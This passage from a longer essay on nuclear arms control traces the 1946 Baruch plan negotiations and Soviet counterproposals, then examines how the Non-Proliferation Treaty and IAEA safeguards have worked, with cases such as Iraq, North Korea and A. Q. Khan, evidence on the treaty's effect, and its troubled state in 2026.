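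The licensed activities depended partly on a technical mistake. The Authority would lease only "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed nobody could easily use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that denaturing of this kind is not technically possible. Diluting uranium helps, because a bomb maker would have to enrich it again, but in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. An authority that relied on denaturing would have spread bomb material around the world under licence. It might have discovered the error through its own research, but then it would have had to take fuel back from states that had built their power supply around it.

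Ownership also did not remove one of the main difficulties of inspection. The Authority's geologists would need to enter any country that might have uranium. The consultants hoped to reduce this access as surveys ruled out one region after another, but insisted on a right to return anywhere. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin opposed letting foreign missions into the Soviet Union to inspect or monitor. He had practical reasons, since a map of Soviet mines and plants would have helped anyone planning to bomb them. Ownership settles what a known plant is for, but someone still has to search for unknown ones, and that search creates the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe between reassuring other countries and exposing the one being searched.

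The claim that nobody could hide a bomb programme also depends on that access. The Soviet programme was enormous, yet its first test surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners, who had no geologists in the country.

### A seizure that everyone would see

Once the plan was fully working, no country would legally own bombs, the material for them or the plants that made it. But a government could still send soldiers to seize the Authority's plants on its territory. The consultants answered this objection in their chapter on the transition (also on Atomic Archive). The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance" between them. A seizure would then be an unmistakable sign of warlike intent, and the other powers would still be able to respond.

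Other countries could respond to a seizure by taking over the plants on their own soil. Suppose one country seizes a plant and needs 12 months to make a bomb, and a rival takes a month to decide to do the same. If both work equally fast, the rival is only a month behind. The first country gains little from such a short lead, particularly if it needs more than one bomb to win a war. This response requires no vote in an international council and no invasion of the first country.

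The drawback was a much shorter breakout time. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN, thought a country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only 12 months after seizing one of the Authority's plants, or less if it had prepared in secret. The consultants were in effect trading years of breakout time for near-certain detection on the first day. That was reasonable for great powers with plants of their own, but a small country without one would have had to rely on others.

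The balance also works only if the world can tolerate several states having a weapon for a while. It would deter a state that wanted to win a war with a few atomic bombs, but it would not protect against a black-ball technology.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, kept the idea of a powerful Authority but added enforcement. The consultants had deliberately avoided enforcement, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

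Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The treaty would fix penalties in advance for five offences, including possessing an atomic bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and deliberately obstructing its work. Baruch told the Commission that the bomb "does not wait upon debate," and he wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over such penalties because a violator might have a bomb within a year.

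Removing the veto would have shortened the decision stage of the second inequality, but perhaps not by enough to matter. Zaidi and Dafoe call the veto strategically irrelevant, and several Americans said much the same in 1946. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would collapse whatever the voting rules. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, added that the other parties would then be free to act on their own, and could even go to war. The United States could have fought despite a veto, and the Soviet Union could have resisted punishment even if it had lost a vote.

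The veto would have mattered more if the violator were a small country backed by a great power. A clear legal decision might then have persuaded the protector to stand aside, or other states to join in enforcement. But Baruch's argument was mainly about the great powers, and he emphasized the veto so much in public that he left himself little room to compromise on it.

His other changes also made the plan harder for Moscow to accept. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he reduced the Authority's role in mining and refining and left more of this work to private companies. That weakened the main advantage of the consultants' plan, because inspectors would again have to check whether a lawful mine was sending its ore to the right place. He also wanted the survey of uranium to come first. The Soviet Union would have revealed its resources while the United States was still making bombs, and the Americans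 could then have abandoned the plan having given up little.

A later version of the plan still allowed one veto. On 16 December Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, sent Moscow the text that Baruch wanted in the Commission's report (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). Under that text, the treaty would take effect only after every state whose participation was necessary for success had ratified it. The Soviet Union was plainly such a state, so it could have stopped the plan from starting by refusing to ratify. Once it had ratified, it could no longer have vetoed punishment.

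### Ban first, control later

Gromyko presented a very different treaty on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech. Australia, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico backed the American proposals the same day, according to *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946).

Gromyko later quoted his draft in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Under it, states would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Within six months they would pass laws with severe penalties for violations. Two UN committees would handle the exchange of scientific information and check that states kept the agreement. The Security Council would oversee both committees, with the veto intact. According to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, Gromyko said in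 July 1946 that each state should punish violators within its own borders.

On paper, this was by far the faster plan, because only the United States had bombs to destroy, and it had very few. But the Americans would have had to give them up before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

Gromyko argued in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) that the American plan tried to preserve one country's monopoly and postponed the ban indefinitely, because nobody could say when the system of control would be complete. Meanwhile, he said, the United States was using its continued production of bombs to put pressure on others. He complained that eight months had been lost. He wanted states to agree on the ban at once and work out the controls afterwards, because a detailed control system would take time to design even if the talks went well.

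Gromyko also appealed to precedent. States had already agreed to ban the use of poison gas and germ warfare, so they should be able to ban a weapon that was even more dangerous to civilians. But the Geneva Protocol was a weak model because it let countries make and store gas, so a government that suspected its enemy of cheating could still retaliate with its own stocks. Gromyko was asking the United States to give up its means of retaliation. In 1948, when critics said that states might break a ban, he replied that the same objection applied to every treaty. That was true, but under most treaties a state that complies is not left defenceless against an atomic bomb if another state cheats.

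Gromyko agreed that violators deserved punishment but wanted the Security Council to impose it only if all five permanent members agreed. He argued that dropping this rule would mean assuming from the start that the great powers themselves would cheat. The Council also had a majority friendly to the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, as saying that the controlling body would in reality probably be American.

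The United States replied that a ban without control would be worse than no ban. Warren Austin, who took over from Baruch, told the Security Council in March 1947 that the Soviet plan would start an atomic arms race and might encourage war, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Refutes Soviet on Atomic Issue and Carries U.N.O*. The country was also rapidly sending its soldiers home, and its planners counted on the bomb to balance the much larger Soviet army in Europe.

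Later experience supports the American objection to a ban without inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. But the Soviet objection was also sound. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union, which did not yet have the bomb, to expose its secrets first and trust the United States to disarm later.

### Twelve months of talks, 44 months to a Soviet bomb

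The months in the table run from the day Acheson's committee began work, and are rounded.

| Date | Event | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 1946 | Acheson's committee begins work | 0 |
| 24 January 1946 | The UN General Assembly creates the Atomic Energy Commission | 1 |
| 17 March 1946 | The consultants' report goes to Byrnes | 2 |
| 14 June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan | 5 |
| 19 June 1946 | Gromyko presents the Soviet plan | 5 |
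| 30 December 1946 | The Commission approves its report along American lines, 10–0 with two abstentions | 12 |
| March 1947 | The Security Council sends the question back to the Commission | 14 |
| May 1948 | The Commission reports that the talks have reached a stalemate | 28 |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb | 44 |
| November 1949 | The talks end | 46 |

The two abstentions came from the Soviet Union and Poland. In the *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch as U.S. Representative* (1947), Truman called the vote a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. The vote had little practical value, because the Soviet Union, the only other country with a large bomb programme, had not agreed. The Soviet delegate had not taken part in discussing the draft, according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission (1946). The Soviet Union could veto the plan in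 the Security Council, and no vote could oblige it to join a treaty.

Americans disagreed about how long their monopoly on the bomb would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American wartime science, predicted in September 1944 that the lead would last no more than three or four years. They were nearly right, since the Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. The consultants' report said people generally accepted that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union had the bomb less than three and a half years after the report. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

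These errors affected the talks because officials who expected a long monopoly had less reason to make concessions for a ban. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry to catch up quickly and that its uranium was too poor. If he and others had believed Bush and Conant, they might have valued an agreement more, but they might also have pressed harder for an attack.

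### Whether speed was the obstacle

The first stages went quickly. The consultants and the committee produced the most detailed American plan for international control in ten weeks, and the UN had both the American and Soviet proposals within five and a half months. If all twelve members of the Commission had agreed in December 1946, they would have had 32 months before the Soviet test.

Ratification could have taken all of that time. At the median pace of the bans discussed earlier, six years and seven months, the plan would have taken effect in January 1953, counting from Baruch's speech. That is more than three years after the Soviet test. At the Mine Ban Treaty's pace, it would have taken effect in November 1948, about nine months before the test. Even then, the Authority would still have had to survey the world's uranium and take over the plants, and the consultants expected it to need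 years to reach full operation.

The Soviet government chose to build the bomb, and if it had wanted the treaty, it could have stopped work while the other governments ratified. The date of the Soviet test therefore shows how long the American monopoly lasted, but it is a poor measure of how quickly the Soviet Union and the United States would have needed to act if both had wanted the treaty.

They were not willing, and extra time did little to change that. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, concludes that the two sides' opening positions changed very little over the following years of talks. The Commission spent six and a half months on the plan before its first vote and almost three years on it afterwards. A faster procedure would only have brought the same disagreement to a vote sooner.

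Time may have mattered more before the talks began. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating before an arms race developed, but they did not. More than fifteen months passed between Bush and Conant's warning and the appointment of Acheson's committee. In August 1945, after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. An offer made in 1944 would have reached him before he committed to it. It would also have revealed the secret in wartime, although Soviet spies had already learned much of it.

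Negotiating could itself speed up a rival's programme, because the Commission could not judge a plan without some knowledge of the technology. The consultants accepted that sharing all the theoretical knowledge might shorten a rival's programme by perhaps a year, or not at all, and they proposed releasing information in stages. Much of the information was already public. In August 1945 the US government had published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it made the bomb, and the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

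### Whether a different offer could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than were needed to produce it. Any staged plan would have favoured one side at some point, and the American and Soviet governments disagreed about how much each stage was worth. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like preparation for an attack. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb, Stalin wanted one of his own, and the two countries were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Confused policymaking made matters worse, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt better policymaking would have been enough. They think success would have required a much larger change, such as less conflict over Europe and Asia, military equality between the two powers, or perhaps Stalin's death in 1945.

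Wallace made the best contemporary case for a different offer in a July 1946 letter to Truman. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He argued that Baruch was asking it to give up both immediately, after which the United States would decide whether to keep negotiating. Wu also criticises American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet needs.

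The United States could have made a fairer offer by stopping bomb production when the uranium survey began, opening its own mines and plants to the same survey, and leaving the veto alone, because the veto was worth little. The State Department had already accepted some flexibility in December 1945, when its plan let work on one stage begin before the previous stage was complete. Stopping production would not have weakened the country much for the first year or two, because it had only 13 bombs even at the end of 1947.

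Despite the stalemate, the Soviet Union also moved a little closer to the American position on some points. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center paper by the historian David Holloway, examines cables from Stalin's archive. On 7 November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to approve permanent international control of atomic energy with special inspection bodies, and Stalin did so two days later. In February 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that an international control body could decide some matters by majority vote, including inspection, as long as the veto still applied to sanctions. In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that the ban come first and proposed that the ban and the controls take effect together.

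The same cables give reasons to doubt that Stalin wanted a deal. Molotov asked for the change because the Americans were criticising Soviet proposals for leaving out control. Skobel'tsyn had written to him in October that the Soviet position looked weak for the same reason. Both men may only have wanted a better argument. Holloway notes that the documents do not show that Stalin or Molotov thought agreement possible or desirable, and the bomb programme continued at full speed. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

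Gromyko's recollection is not conclusive, since he was defending his own past and had never seen Stalin receive a better offer. A fairer plan would also have had to pass the US Senate, where a treaty needs two thirds of the votes, and Truman had picked Baruch partly because a softer negotiator would have alarmed conservatives. A fairer plan would probably have failed too. It would still have been worth offering, because the United States would have lost little and learned whether Stalin's acceptance of inspectors was sincere.

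Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the episode for lessons about later technologies such as AI, warn against reading too much into its outcome. It is a single case, one large shock could have changed the result, and their evidence is far better for American decisions than for Soviet ones. They therefore recommend learning more from how the people involved formed their beliefs and made their choices than from their failure. The dispute over who should disarm or open up first is good evidence of this kind, because it appears in both American and Soviet records and would arise whenever one state already has the weapon.

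## What nuclear non-proliferation has prevented and missed

The talks on the 1946 plan broke down over who should disarm or accept inspections first. Later diplomats avoided that dispute by leaving existing bombs alone and trying to stop more countries from building them. The result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which almost every state has joined. Inspectors have used it for more than fifty years to catch states that try to build a forbidden weapon.

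The inspection agency, the IAEA, is older than the treaty. President Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes in December 1953, and states founded the agency in 1957. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, calls it a weaker version of the Authority proposed in 1946. The agency would oversee nuclear material but not own it. By then prospectors had found so much uranium that owning every mine no longer looked workable. Eisenhower's programme also helped some countries towards a bomb. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

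### Eleven years to a treaty

In October 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed that the UN General Assembly act to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. By then only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested one. Aiken withdrew his first resolution for lack of support but kept raising the subject. In December 1961 the Assembly unanimously called for a treaty under which the nuclear powers would keep control of their weapons and other states would not make or acquire any.

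The superpowers then argued for years about West Germany. The United States was considering a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, and the Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed West Germany a share in controlling nuclear weapons. After the United States dropped the idea, the two governments agreed on the main wording around the end of 1966. They presented identical drafts in August 1967, with the inspection article left blank because they had not yet agreed on it. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it.

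That was 11 years and five months after Aiken's proposal, compared with a median of six years and seven months for the bans discussed earlier. Two more countries tested a weapon in the meantime, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964. Israel probably assembled its first bombs in 1967 but has never acknowledged having any.

A faster treaty might not have stopped France or China. The French government had ordered preparations for a test before Aiken spoke, and China had started its programme in 1955. Neither country joined the treaty until 1992. Some of the countries that worried diplomats most in the 1960s also joined late. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

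### An unequal bargain

The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

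The promises differ greatly in precision. A country without the bomb must not build one once it joins, and inspectors check that it complies. The five recognized nuclear powers have no deadline for disarming, and the treaty provides no inspectors to check their progress.

The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on these terms because the treaty protected their lead and did not require them to give up any weapons. They also used offers and threats to get some of their allies and clients to sign. But the treaty also benefited other countries. A state without the bomb is safer if its neighbours don't have one either, and inspections let each of them show that it is keeping its promise.

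Countries without the bomb had some leverage at first, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty would run for 25 years before members decided whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent. *A subtle call to greatness* attributes this largely to American dominance after the Cold War, which let Washington entrench an arrangement that many governments considered unjust. A permanent treaty is safer than one that can lapse, but the other members could no longer threaten to let it expire if the five recognized nuclear powers failed to disarm.

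### Racing the bomb maker

Safeguards work much like an audit. A state reports how much nuclear material it has and where the material moves. Inspectors then compare the reports with the plant's records, count and measure items, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They assume that a state that cheats will try to hide it, perhaps by replacing real fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection.

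How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a state could turn stolen material into a bomb. The IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone could possibly make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. "Conversion time" is how long it takes to turn that material into finished metal components. The detection goals in the table come from the glossary's 2001 edition, which says detection time should roughly match conversion time.

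| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Oxides and other unirradiated compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

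When the IAEA calculates conversion times, it assumes that a cheating state has already built the necessary factories, tested its methods with substitute materials and made all the non-nuclear parts. The times don't include transporting the stolen material or assembling the bomb, so the breakout time is a little longer. The one-month, three-month and one-year goals apply unless the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, in which case inspectors may have more time.

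Even if they are met, the detection goals leave little or no margin. For metal, the goal is about three times the conversion time. A detection goal as long as the breakout time leaves no time to decide and act. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* counts the response among the factors in whether an agreement can last.

An inspection can also miss a theft. When inspectors check a sample of the material, the 2001 glossary counts a 90 per cent chance of detection as high and a 20 per cent chance as low. At the low level, inspectors would need four independent inspections for a better than even chance of detecting a loss. They also have to limit false alarms, usually to no more than 5 per cent of the tests in which nothing is missing.

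Plants that handle powders and liquids are harder to check than those that handle fuel rods, which can be counted. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A state could therefore remove a little each week and hide the loss among ordinary measurement errors. Cameras, seals and more frequent checks reduce this danger, but accounts alone can't rule it out.

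### Two invented thefts

Suppose a state with a secret enrichment plant takes 1.5 tonnes of uranium, enriched to 5 per cent, from a fuel factory. The material contains 75 kg of uranium-235, and the state needs 12 months to turn it into bomb components. Inspectors arrive five months later, notice a shortfall and spend a month ruling out a mistake. Governments take three months to decide on a response and two more to stop the programme. They succeed after 11 months, one month before the components would have been ready. If the theft had happened the day after an annual inspection, the inspectors could have met their goal but found the shortfall too late for governments to stop the programme.

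Now suppose the state takes highly enriched uranium metal containing 25 kg of uranium-235 the day after a monthly inspection and finishes the weapon components in 10 days. The inspectors would discover the loss about 20 days after that. Even a camera that raised the alarm within an hour would leave other governments only 10 days to decide on a response and carry it out.

The only reliable protection in the second case is for the state not to have the metal. Since 1978 the United States has helped countries convert research reactors from highly enriched fuel to fuel that is much harder to use in a bomb. This lengthens breakout time without requiring faster inspectors or diplomats. A ban on another technology would benefit from a similar step if people could replace one of its ingredients with something less dangerous.

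### Far fewer nuclear states than people feared

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists nine today. They are the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea, and India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed, but returned them to Russia by the end of 1996 and joined the treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

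CSIS, an American think tank, reports in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty's safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. That is an impressive record for a ban of this size. But Kennedy's figure was a warning about what could happen, so the gap between it and the nine countries that have nuclear weapons doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. The record also leaves out members that tried to build a bomb and failed, or prepared for one before leaving.

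South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them all up. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it built its six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert. Pressure from several governments made South Africa call off a planned test, but it went on to build the bombs. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme closed around the start of 1990. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending and his government was preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid.

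South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, after dismantling its bombs, but did not admit that it had built them until March 1993. It then opened its records and let inspectors visit almost anywhere. The inspectors worked out how much enriched uranium the country had produced and found no sign that any was missing. This shows that inspectors can check a past programme if the government wants them to succeed. The treaty gave South Africa a way to prove that it had disarmed, but had much less to do with its decision to disarm.

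### Iraq's other buildings

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969 and accepted safeguards. During the 1980s it secretly tried to enrich uranium by several methods, including one from the Manhattan Project that used giant electromagnets. Most experts considered that method obsolete and were not looking for it. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that inspectors visited about twice a year. The inspectors checked the declared material and found it all there, but they had no routine right to look in the other buildings.

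After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began rushing to build a single bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its declared reactor fuel. It planned to extract the uranium between two inspections. War stopped the attempt a few months later. Inspectors did not learn of it until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

Inspectors found Iraq's larger enrichment programme sooner because its defeat in the Gulf War gave them powers they had never had. In April 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and open any site to inspection. That June, inspectors near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying away the enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Estimates vary, but many experts think Iraq had been one to three years from a bomb.

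Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) find that the biggest changes in safeguards came after 1991. The IAEA started wiping surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material, which can reveal undeclared work. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that requires states to report much more, including uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. It also lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

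Agreeing on the reform took six years even though nobody could deny the failure, and each state then had to accept it separately. The IAEA has counted 136 states with the protocol in force, more than two thirds of those with safeguards agreements. The protocol is still voluntary, so a government that wants to hide something can decline it, although declining may attract suspicion.

### North Korea's early warning

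Inspectors did much better in North Korea. The country joined the treaty in 1985 but put off accepting safeguards until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Within months, inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. It announced in March that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended.

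Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two modern reactors. Inspectors watched about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and declared on 10 January 2003 that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, because it counted the notice it had given ten years earlier. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

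Peh and Park (2026) argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that this was not simply a failure of the treaty. Neither the treaty nor the IAEA can punish anyone. Their job is to find violations and produce evidence that other governments trust, and they did so early enough to make the 1994 agreement possible. Peh and Park contrast this with Iraq, where inspectors noticed nothing before 1991.

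They are right about what the inspectors did, but a ban also needs the steps that follow inspection. More than 13 years passed between North Korea's refusal of an inspection and its nuclear test, far longer than any breakout time in the IAEA's table, so better detection would have made little difference. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, five days after the test.

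North Korea exposed another weakness in the treaty. A member can acquire reactors and expertise for peaceful purposes, then legally leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. If it already has spent reactor fuel and a plant to process it, the notice period is no longer than the upper estimate of how long it takes to turn the plutonium in that fuel into bomb parts, so other governments would have to treat the notice itself as a warning that it may be building a bomb.

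### A. Q. Khan's customers

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a supplier to Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company. He took home designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and helped Pakistan build its bomb. From the late 1980s he and a group of businessmen also sold centrifuge technology to other countries, including Iran, North Korea and Libya.

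A. Q. Khan's network avoided export controls by spreading the work among companies in several countries. A factory in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge parts, and traders in Dubai handled shipments. Safeguards offered little protection because inspectors counted nuclear material rather than the enrichment equipment Khan sold. Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Khan's customers did not declare what they bought.

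American and British intelligence agencies eventually penetrated the network. In October 2003 a German-owned ship was heading for Libya when the authorities diverted it to Italy and found centrifuge parts on board. Libya agreed in December to give up its programme, and inspectors discovered that it had also received drawings of a nuclear warhead. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day.

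A. Q. Khan's network had been selling nuclear technology for about 16 years when it was exposed. The exposure helped persuade the Security Council to adopt Resolution 1540, but the designs had already spread. Even so, Libya was still far from a bomb after years of buying equipment. It had the drawings and many of the parts but lacked the engineers to make a complicated plant work. A technology that a buyer could copy and use immediately would have spread much further in that time.

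### How much the treaty caused

Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015) treats the treaty's long record as proof that agreements among many states can make the world safer. As with other treaties, that record is hard to interpret because states chose whether to join, and those that didn't want the bomb had the least reason to refuse.

A simple comparison of treaty members with non-members could mislead, as an invented example shows. Imagine 100 countries, of which 20 want nuclear weapons and will pursue them whether or not they sign a treaty banning them. The treaty attracts 78 of the 80 uninterested countries and 5 of the 20 interested ones. About 6 per cent of members then pursue the bomb, compared with 88 per cent of non-members. The treaty would look very effective even though it had not changed any country's behaviour.

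CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 quantitative studies that the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed. Six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Because nuclear programmes are secret, historians disagree about when they began and ended, and there are so few cases that reclassifying one or two can change a study's result.

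Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for self-selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used a country's known characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in a given year. They then paired members with non-members that looked very similar, including in this likelihood, and compared how many in each group pursued the bomb. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

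The method works only if the researchers can measure everything that affects both joining the treaty and wanting the bomb. A government's private ambitions are the most important of these influences and among the hardest to measure, because a government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that unmeasured influences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical estimate so far, but doubts that statistics can ever fully settle the question.

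Individual cases partly support the objection. Sweden had largely given up its plans for a bomb before the treaty opened for signature. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry by agreeing in 1991 to inspect each other, and joined the treaty only in 1995 and 1998. In all three countries, joining mostly confirmed a decision the government had already made.

The treaty can hold a country to its decision not to build nuclear weapons even after its leaders change. A new government that wants the bomb has to expel inspectors or deceive them, and both are risky. According to a statistical model described by the Rising Powers Initiative, the treaty and related institutions discouraged countries without a weapons programme from starting one, but made countries that already had one less likely to give it up. If that is right, a ban does most of its good before anyone starts a programme.

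Alliances are another explanation for restraint. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all rely on American protection, and the United States could threaten to withdraw it. In the early 1970s South Korea began a secret weapons programme and tried to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. The United States threatened the security relationship and the financing of reactors, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. It had ratified the treaty the year before, also under foreign pressure. Most of the pressure in this case came from the alliance, but the treaty gave the Americans a clear rule to enforce and made a secret programme harder to resume.

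Technical difficulty explains some other cases. Libya failed even with Khan's help, and Iraq spent a decade and a great deal of money without finishing a bomb. But difficulty can't explain why Japan has no bomb, since it holds more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, about a thousand significant quantities. Japan refrains for political reasons, including the American alliance, public opinion and the treaty, whose effects are hard to separate.

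The treaty probably prevented some countries from building the bomb, but it probably could not have done so alone. It depended on fissile material being hard to make and on powerful states being willing to pressure their allies. *Durable institution under fire?* notes that much of the treaty's success came while two superpowers, and later one, dominated world politics, and questions whether it will hold as power spreads among more countries. A new ban could not count on either a scarce material or dominant powers.

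### The treaty in late 2026

The IAEA now inspects most thoroughly in countries that don't have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in India, Israel and Pakistan, the agency's conclusions covered only the material and facilities under safeguards. In the five recognised nuclear states, they covered material in selected facilities that those states had offered for inspection.

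Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. In May 2026 the conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, while Iran objected and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous".

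Delegates had already weakened the text to try to reach agreement. Geo News reports that the last draft no longer mentioned North Korea's nuclear programme or directly called on the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits on their arsenals. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue had also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022, and thinks the conferences should stop focusing on such issues. Members' obligations have not changed, because they do not depend on a final document. But a forum in which a few states can block any conclusion is unlikely to repair the treaty's withdrawal clause or strengthen inspections. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear technology.

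The promise to disarm looks even weaker. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. The treaty expired in February 2026. President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to the main limits for another year and said he wanted a new agreement that includes China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. American officials have accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume American testing.

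The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. Equal limits at the old American and Russian level would let China build many more weapons, while equal percentage cuts would preserve its disadvantage.

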